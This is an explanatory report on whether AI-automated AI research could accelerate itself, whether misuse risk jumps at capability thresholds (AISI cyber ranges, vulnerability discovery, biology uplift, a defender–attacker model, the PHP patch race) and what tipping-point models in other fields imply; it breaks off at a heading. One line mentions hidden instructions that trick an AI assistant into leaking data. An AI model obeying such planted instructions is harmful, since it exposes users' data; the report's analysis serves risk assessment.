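If AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, progress may keep speeding up, because better AI will do more of the research behind the next AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

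### Where the tipping point lies

Doubling software efficiency, S, halves the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

A standard model of research gives the proportional growth rate of S as I^λ · S^(−β), where I is research input, including researchers' work and the computing power for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when input rises, and is below 1 if additional researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly problems get harder. If β is 0.5, for example, a given input produces half the proportional growth rate once S has quadrupled.

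For software efficiency (S) to keep growing at a constant rate, I^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, where I is research input. Each doubling of I then brings λ/β doublings of S. This ratio, r, is the returns to research.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Then I is proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and every improvement speeds up the next without any more people or chips. If r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop, because the AI researchers keep working. In the toy model at the start, k had a similar role, but progress eventually stopped when k was below 1.

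In this example, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.4, then λ is 0.7 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, or about 13% less time. If r is 0.7, then λ is 0.35 and each doubling takes 2^0.15 times as long as the one before, or about 11% more time.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 9.1 months | 15.3 months | 8.3 years |
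| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Taken literally, the formula for r = 1.4 produces infinitely many doublings within 46 months. That can't happen, and a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, rejected a literal singularity for the same reason. The 39th doubling would take less than a day, which is too short to train and test a large model. Efficiency also has limits. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. An r above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up for a while, and the important question is how far it gets before it reaches a limit.

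Progress can become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. Suppose research input is S^a times a fixed amount of human work, where a is the weight of AI's contribution, between 0 and 1. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(aλ−β), and progress sustains itself once a × r is above 1. If r is below 1, even full automation is not enough. If r is 1.4, the threshold is a = 0.71. A company that passed this threshold would see no sudden change, because just above it each doubling is only slightly quicker than the last.

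### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They assume that both triple every year, which puts r at about 1, on the border. But estimates of software efficiency growth vary widely across the studies they collect. The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply if research input triples every year.

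| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the figure covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research input is uncertain too. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If input only doubles each year, every value of r in the table would be 1.6 times as high. More recently, input may have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower r unless software efficiency also improved faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

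We can't tell from these figures whether the true value is above or below 1. Tom Davidson, who has written several of the main papers on the subject, once put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone at about 65%, according to *the ai explosion might never happen*. He did not expect the acceleration to last indefinitely.

### How much does a better model help?

The calculation so far assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles research input. Cunningham and colleagues tried to check this against data. By their figures, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research input, so each point must raise it by at least 15%.

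They then estimated how much each point has added to productivity so far. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers said AI made them four times as productive. If that is right, each point added about 9%, and doubling software efficiency now multiplies research input by about 1.5 instead of 2.

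At the highest r in the table, 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges. It also measures only what people think they produce, and research needs experiments as well. By Anthropic's conversion, described in the last section, a fourfold gain for staff makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is 1.6% a point, roughly a ninth of what is needed at r = 1 and still far below the 7% needed at r = 2.1.

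The paper predicts that the gain per point will rise, noting that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic's later figures don't show this yet. Its staff's estimates of their own productivity gain rose from fourfold in the spring to twelvefold in October, while its models gained about 14 points on the company's own index. That is 8% per point, about the same as before. Both numbers are self-reported, so this is weak evidence, but if the loop were close to its tipping point, the gain per point should probably have risen.

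Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who summarised the paper in a METR note of the same name, call the calibration very loose. None of the reasons for expecting an acceleration to fade seems overwhelming to them, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Chips, people and harder problems

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, adding more researchers will keep speeding up progress. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, a thousand times as many AI researchers with the same chips will run no more experiments than before. In that case, a in the formula falls towards zero, and the feedback dies out whatever the value of r.

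*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. The results, from two versions of the model, were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. If techniques that work on small models usually work on large ones, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing power, but if those techniques often fail on large models, researchers need the large runs.

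Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so without more chips, better algorithms might eventually stop making models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that an AI with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones.

The last human tasks could also slow research down. The formula with *a* assumes that AI can gradually replace people, but some steps may still need a person. If 5% of the work stays human and the rest becomes instant, research can become at most 20 times as fast. If 1% stays human, the limit is 100 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in the company's own work if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

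A jump seems most plausible here, because a small gain in AI's ability could automate the last 1% of the work and remove the limit all at once. Research would then speed up sharply, at least until the shortage of chips became the next limit.

AI may also improve some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also think AI could get much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as writing efficient code, without improving as much at anything else. Self-sustaining AI research might then do little for the wider economy at first.

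Problems may also get harder more quickly than they used to. In the r = 1.4 case, if β rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as researchers use up the easier ideas, r falls to about 0.9 and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Revenue, however, makes self-sustaining growth more likely, because better AI earns more money to pay for the chips and data that make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the software loop, and the two together could pass the tipping point even if neither would alone. The revenue loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and power supplies.

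### The case against an explosion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. OpenAI's data provide an example. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling of AI activity came with about 7% more experiments. This may understate the benefit, since researchers could have used some of the tokens to choose better experiments or analyse the results. Even so, the increase is very small if the AI was doing work that had been holding research back.

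In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calculation above, using Anthropic's conversion, gave a factor of nine. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. He still expects very fast progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

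Naam's follow-up essay questions how much large numbers of AI researchers can add. He says one well-known model, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which would put λ at about 1.4. Naam finds much smaller gains in experiments where many AI agents work together on hard problems. Each tenfold increase in agents often adds the same small amount, or less. If that is true of AI research, λ shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows, and r shrinks with it.

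Naam's point about numbers is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence from a billion copies of today's models. It is weaker against the feedback loop as a whole, because better software produces better AI researchers as well as more of them. A million copies of GPT-3.5 probably couldn't do the work of one good 2026 model. The argument would be decisive only if improvements in quality also had steeply diminishing returns.

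Another view is that AI uses up the easiest ideas first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and then stops. One of their examples is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days. Around 20 of them helped, and together these cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself but didn't consider them groundbreaking.

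METR has measured the same pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent's first gains cost less, but its progress had almost stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. The agent's results came from a single run, so the exact figures are unreliable. If the pattern is general, each new model will produce a burst of improvements and then stall. Companies release models so often that these bursts would add up to fairly smooth progress.

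Economists have made a broader version of this argument. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work rises fast enough. In the first table above, ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row, including the one where progress accelerates.

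### What the other side replies

Anthropic replies to the sceptics that AI research depends little on rare insights. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. In one of the company's regular tests, a model must make the training code for a small AI run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

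In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that would otherwise be lost through weak supervision, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. This matters because a loop that improves only small models won't build a better successor.

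There is less evidence on the models' research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This is progress on the test, but beating people at moments chosen because they made a mistake is much easier than beating them in general.

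Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, thinks AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and three years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has answers a computer can check, so models can practise it thousands of times. An automated researcher that worked day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

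The comparison with mathematics is the strongest reason to doubt any forecast that relies on today's weaknesses. AI went from being unable to do mathematics to being better at it than anyone in a very short time. But checking a proof takes little computing, while checking whether an idea improves the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's argument therefore works well for the parts of AI research that small experiments can settle. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine how large those parts are.

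### What would separate the two views

The clearest test would be to hold chips and staff constant. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take less time than the last if the process is self-sustaining, or more time if Naam is right. No leading company is likely to try this, and faster progress alone proves little while spending is also rising. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics raised this objection to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. They thought the company's gains came from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster.

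Companies could still publish enough data for a good estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of software efficiency inside each company, the shares of research spending that go to people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A company could also give some research teams its newest model and similar teams the previous one, with the same computing budget. If the models were one ECI point apart, the teams with the newer model would have to produce about 15% more research to reach the paper's threshold, while a gain of 1% or 2% would support Naam's view.

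One way to test the apple-picking view is to give each new model the same research problem and a budget large enough for it to run out of ideas. If each generation stops at about the same point, the easy ideas are running out. If each gets much further than the last, especially on full-scale models, the loop is getting stronger.

It would take a long time to tell from progress data alone whether AI research had become self-sustaining. In the earlier example, the first two doublings take about 11 months if r is 1.4 and 13 months if it is 0.7. The third then takes 4.5 months or 7.4 months, a ratio of 1.6. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, made with inside access, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is a wider spread. A funder could easily be a year into a self-sustaining acceleration before the measurements showed it.

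## Does misuse risk rise steadily or at a threshold?

The harm that people can do with AI may rise suddenly even if AI capability rises smoothly. Many people who would like to do serious harm lack one skill or enough money, and a small improvement in AI could make up for either. Better AI also helps defenders, so the danger depends on which side gains more from each improvement. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where AI has improved quickly and successes are easy to count.

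### How steady gains can cause abrupt changes

An attack, like the 20-step tasks discussed earlier, fails if any necessary step fails. Better AI may therefore make little difference until it helps with the step the attacker is most likely to fail. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of success at each of four steps and a 2% chance at a fifth. The attack then has about a 2% chance of succeeding. Raising the four easy steps to 100% barely changes this, but raising the hard step to 50% gives the attack a 48% chance.

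AI can also reduce the skill an attack requires, and the number of people able to carry it out then grows unevenly. If skill is normally distributed, about 32 adults in a million can carry out an attack that requires skill four standard deviations above the mean. Lowering the requirement to three standard deviations increases that number about 43-fold, and lowering it to two increases the number another 17-fold.

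Very few of these people want to cause a disaster. The table assumes a population of a billion adults, that one in a million of them would try to cause one, and that willingness is independent of skill. If n is the expected number of people who are both able and willing, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − e^(−n).

| Skill required, in standard deviations above the mean | Able, per million adults | Able and willing, per billion adults | Chance of at least one |
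|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1.35 | 74% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 23 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 158,655 | 159 | Almost 100% |

For a harm that one person could cause but hardly anyone wants to, the danger rises most sharply as the expected number of attackers approaches one. Fraud is different because many people are willing to commit it. If one adult in a thousand were willing, there would already be about 32 capable attackers at the highest requirement, and easier tools would add to that number.

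The real numbers could be very different, because skill isn't a single quantity, groups can pool their skills, and a capable person may still lack materials or money. The 43-fold figure also depends entirely on the shape of the far end of the skill distribution, which nobody has measured.

For attackers who want money, the important threshold is where an attack costs less than it earns. Suppose a criminal demands $10,000 from each victim and 3% pay, so a break-in earns $300 on average. The criminal would lose money on average if each break-in cost $429, but would profit from attacking every such victim at $168. Those were the costs of breaking into a test network in 2026 with two successive OpenAI models, though a real criminal would also have to collect the ransom and avoid arrest. Victims also differ in how much they would pay, so falling costs would probably make one group after another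 worth attacking, causing total attacks to rise more gradually.

### Hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test had become too easy to measure that model's ability properly.

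AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to attack. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version of the same model finished twice as many runs, so the danger can rise without the release of a new model.

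AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It has strong security controls, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did.

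| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

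(The Zero Energy counts, from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short.)

The change from no successes to only successes suggests a threshold, though counts of finished break-ins can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. The samples are also small. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20. But even that model would be far more useful to an attacker than one that always fails.

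The time and money needed per success also fell quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models developed new techniques, testing their own hypotheses and building or repairing tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

These tests make attacks look easier than they would be in practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. The network had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders were responding to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security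 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he adds that the test network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Safeguards on commercial models will also protect people only until open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and users can often remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best of them performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 on tasks that both solved reliably.

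If the gap stays the same, a model that can solve Zero Energy will be available for anyone to download within about seven months of GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do, many more people could become able to mount such an attack on the day an open-weight model is released.

### More flaws found, but few more exploited

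What people do with AI matters more than test results. METR's August 2026 study *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries in several fields. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, had accelerated sharply. The last column below converts each part-year count into a yearly rate.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
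|---|---|---|---|
| curl (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

Many of the new discoveries were minor. In curl, 22 of the 36 were low severity, though the number of more serious ones rose from two to 14. The share of discoveries credited to AI varies widely. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures mention AI. Fear of AI may also have led people to search harder by ordinary means.

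The acceleration was smaller in mathematics. Submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but METR found only three problems on well-known lists that AI had helped solve so far that year. In optimisation, where people try to make programs and algorithms more efficient, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still improving at about its usual rate.

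METR can't say why the fields differ. AI may be better at finding flaws, or people may have spent more on looking for them. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. AI companies may also be keeping their own efficiency gains secret. Whatever the reason, AI can improve at many things at once and still change one activity much sooner than another, so a general capability score is a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive.

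So far, the number of software vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has risen much more slowly than the number discovered. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that 45% more vulnerabilities were disclosed in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. This is mildly reassuring, because public disclosures mostly record what defenders and researchers have found, since criminals have reason to keep their discoveries secret. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so it is too early to conclude that they have fallen behind. The figures also count each flaw once, regardless of how many companies attackers used it against.

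Defenders may struggle to use all these discoveries. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the most underappreciated danger was that AI would find more flaws than organisations could sort through and fix. He expected a painful period followed by much better security, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. The predicted surge in discovered flaws has since happened.

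### Biology

There is less public evidence about biological weapons, and much of it concerns separate steps rather than a whole attack. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recreating a virus, some using AI and others using only the internet. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to produce a plan that AISI judged feasible, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In other AISI studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and models gave more useful help with failed experiments than PhD-level experts did.

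Producing a feasible plan is only one step in the project. If AI makes that step five times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the chance of completing the project rises at most fivefold, which could still leave it tiny. But gains at different steps multiply, so fivefold improvements at three independent steps would raise the overall chance 125-fold. AISI's figure applies to one step, so we can't use it to judge how close biological misuse is to such a rise. The figure is also a year old, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

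### Defence has a threshold too

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models how much defence it takes to make attackers give up. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into leaking data, but the same reasoning could apply to other software.

The defender moves first and chooses the rate m at which it finds flaws before an attack and the rate μ at which it repairs the damage after a successful one. The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort, a, to put into looking for a flaw. Each unit of effort costs c and finds flaws at rate r. A successful attack earns the attacker v per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage.

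The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), then benefits from it for an average time of 1/μ. The expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The attacker's first bit of effort is the most productive, earning vr/(mμ) per unit. If that is no more than c, no amount of effort is worthwhile, so the attacker does nothing. The defender therefore deters attack completely once mμ reaches vr/c. Finding flaws faster and repairing damage faster both help, and a defender who is very good at one can be worse at the other and still deter attack.

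Below this threshold, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − √(mμc/vr). That is 50% for a defender a quarter of the way to the threshold, 29% for one halfway there, and 5% for one 90% of the way. Risk falls steadily to zero as defence improves, so a defender just short of the threshold is almost as safe as one who reaches it.

If the attacker's costs fall from $429 to $168 and nothing else changes, the threshold of defense needed to deter every attack becomes about 2.6 times as high. A defender who had only just met the old threshold would then have a 37% chance of suffering an attack. This is probably the clearest way a modest gain in AI could cause a large rise in attacks, because a system that was not worth attacking becomes worth attacking.

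AI also helps defenders. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed one that would have let intruders impersonate other users. But under the formula, finding flaws faster isn't enough. If AI doubles the number of flaws that attackers find per dollar, the threshold doubles too, so a defender who also finds flaws twice as quickly only keeps up. To gain ground, the defender also has to repair flaws faster, the step that worried Whitehouse.

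The best use of money changes as attacks get cheaper. In one of the paper's examples, where attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by spending all its extra money on faster repair. Its expected time under attack was about 60% lower than that of a defender who could pay only for finding flaws, and its total cost, including losses, was more than a third lower. Deterring every attack can cost more than the attacks would, so a sensible defender may accept some.

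The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real attacks. The model also assumes that an attacker knows how good the defences are and cares about profit. It fits criminals after easy money much better than hostile governments or terrorists, who may value success so highly that no affordable defence would deter them.

### The race to fix PHP

In October 2026, defenders across much of the internet had to race to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models. The developers released emergency fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026), but word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily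 restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). In the model's terms, AI had helped defenders find the flaws first, restricting access gave them time, and after the leak the outcome depended on how fast they could make repairs.

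This is one encouraging case, but it could easily have gone differently if criminals had found the flaws first. It also shows how risk can jump while AI improves smoothly. So many websites depend on the same software that a single discovery can endanger most of them on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

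### Is there a critical point?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI has no critical point. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil, distinguishes an AI system's capability, or its capacity to solve given tasks correctly, from its power to change the world. Power depends on what people let the system do. A very capable AI with no access to bank accounts, laboratories or the internet can do little by itself, and companies have good business reasons not to let AI act without supervision. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that people can stay in control of AI at any level of capability. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

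Some of the cyber evidence supports them. Known exploitation has grown much more slowly than the discovery of flaws, and website owners reduced the danger from the PHP flaws by changing what attackers could reach. AISI's results would probably be different if Zero Energy had a good security team. The threshold depends on the target's defences and on what an attacker could gain, and the evidence doesn't point to one level of capability at which every network becomes defenceless.

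But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people losing control of AI, and their argument is weaker when applied to misuse. A criminal wants the AI to have power and will give it as much access as possible. The victim has no say in that and can only try to limit what the AI can reach. Companies' reasons for supervising their own AI don't restrain someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, which makes it hard to keep dangerous ones away from attackers.

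They accept that self-improving AI could have some discontinuous effects, and they want early warning systems for it. The cyber evidence suggests that smaller discontinuities can happen without self-improvement. A cheaper model, an open-weight release or one flaw in widely used software can cause one.

Slow adoption may make misuse worse. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it. The NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or update them properly, but some of those systems run services that people depend on.

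## What do models of tipping points in other fields say about acting early?

Ecologists, epidemiologists and climate economists have spent decades modelling changes that are hard to undo. They borrowed the term "tipping point" from studies of abrupt social change, according to *Tipping points and cascading transitions*. Their models often favour early action, but less generally than people tend to assume. In some, the threat of a catastrophe is a reason to use up a resource faster.

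### A lake with two stable states

Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds the algae in a lake. While the water is clear, plants on the bottom hold the sediment in place, along with much of the phosphorus. If too much phosphorus flows in, algae cloud the water and the plants die for lack of light. The loose sediment then releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

In a standard simple model, x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and *a* is the yearly inflow. The lake loses phosphorus at a rate bx, and the sediment returns x²/(1 + x²), which is tiny in clear water and levels off in murky water. The phosphorus level therefore changes each year by

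a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Suppose b is 0.52 and the inflow rises slowly from zero. The phosphorus level rises gradually to 0.31 as the inflow approaches 0.074. Beyond that inflow, the clear state no longer exists, and the level climbs to 1.44. Reducing the inflow slightly doesn't bring the clear water back, because the sediment now supplies most of the phosphorus. The lake clears only when the inflow drops below 0.020, a cut of almost three quarters. Ecologists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. If b were below 0.5, the lake would stay murky even with no inflow.

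Hysteresis makes preventing damage much easier than reversing it. A town gives up very little by stopping at an inflow of 0.07, but if it goes slightly too far, it has to eliminate most of its pollution to get clear water back. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* describes the same problem for ecosystems in general, where reducing a harmful activity may not easily restore what it damaged. A town that knew exactly where the tipping point was could still safely wait until it was almost there. The reason to act well before then is that the town may not know the threshold, or may need years to build a treatment plant.

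### Warning signs, and where they fail

A lake near its tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because the feedback has become almost as strong as the processes that clean the water. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down. The table gives results from the same model, with time in years.

| Inflow | Phosphorus in the clear state | Level at which the lake tips | Time to recover halfway from a small disturbance |
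|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.8 years |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 2.5 years |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 7.2 years |

Scientists rarely disturb a lake on purpose, so they look for the effects of slow recovery in ordinary measurements. As recovery slows, random swings get larger and each year's reading becomes more like the previous one. Between the first and last rows, the correlation between successive years rises from about 0.68 to 0.91. With only 20 yearly readings at each inflow, the standard error of that difference is about 0.19, so a real change of 0.23 could easily be mistaken for chance.

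The signal can also fail completely. At an inflow of 0.05, the lake still recovers quickly, but a storm that washed in another 0.46 units of phosphorus would tip it. If the inflow rises quickly, the lake may tip before anyone has collected enough readings to detect the signal. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) adds that early-warning signals can give false alarms, miss real dangers or arrive too late for people to do much. Slow recovery is therefore decent evidence of danger in a system that scientists have measured for a long time, but they can't rely on quick recovery to mean that a system is safe.

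### Why early control of an epidemic is cheap

An epidemic has a threshold where each case causes one more on average. The outbreak grows above that threshold and dies out below it. If each case causes two others, health workers have to prevent just over half of all transmission to stop the growth. That share is the same on the first day as on the fiftieth, as long as few people have become immune, but early on health workers have far fewer people to deal with.

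Suppose an outbreak starts with ten cases and doubles every five days, and that contact tracing would cut new infections per case from 2 to 0.8. Each current case would then lead to four more in total before the outbreak ended (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on).

| Tracing starts | Current cases | Total cases by the end | Time until fewer than one new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 50 | 8 weeks |
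| After 50 days | 10,240 | About 61,000 | 30 weeks |

A delay of seven weeks makes the epidemic more than a thousand times as large and can make control impossible. If the tracers can handle only 500 cases at a time, they have to start within about four weeks. Hiring and training them might take three weeks, which leaves one week to make the decision.

There is, however, a reason to wait briefly. Many infected people infect nobody, and a few infect many others. In a common model of that variation, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out by itself half the time, even though each case causes two others on average. An outbreak that has reached ten current cases dies out by itself only about one time in a thousand. A full response to every case would therefore often be wasted, while waiting for ten cases delays the response by about 17 days and still leaves a small outbreak. The right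 time to respond depends on how quickly cases double, how many alarms are false and how long the response takes to organise.

### When a threat weakens the case for saving

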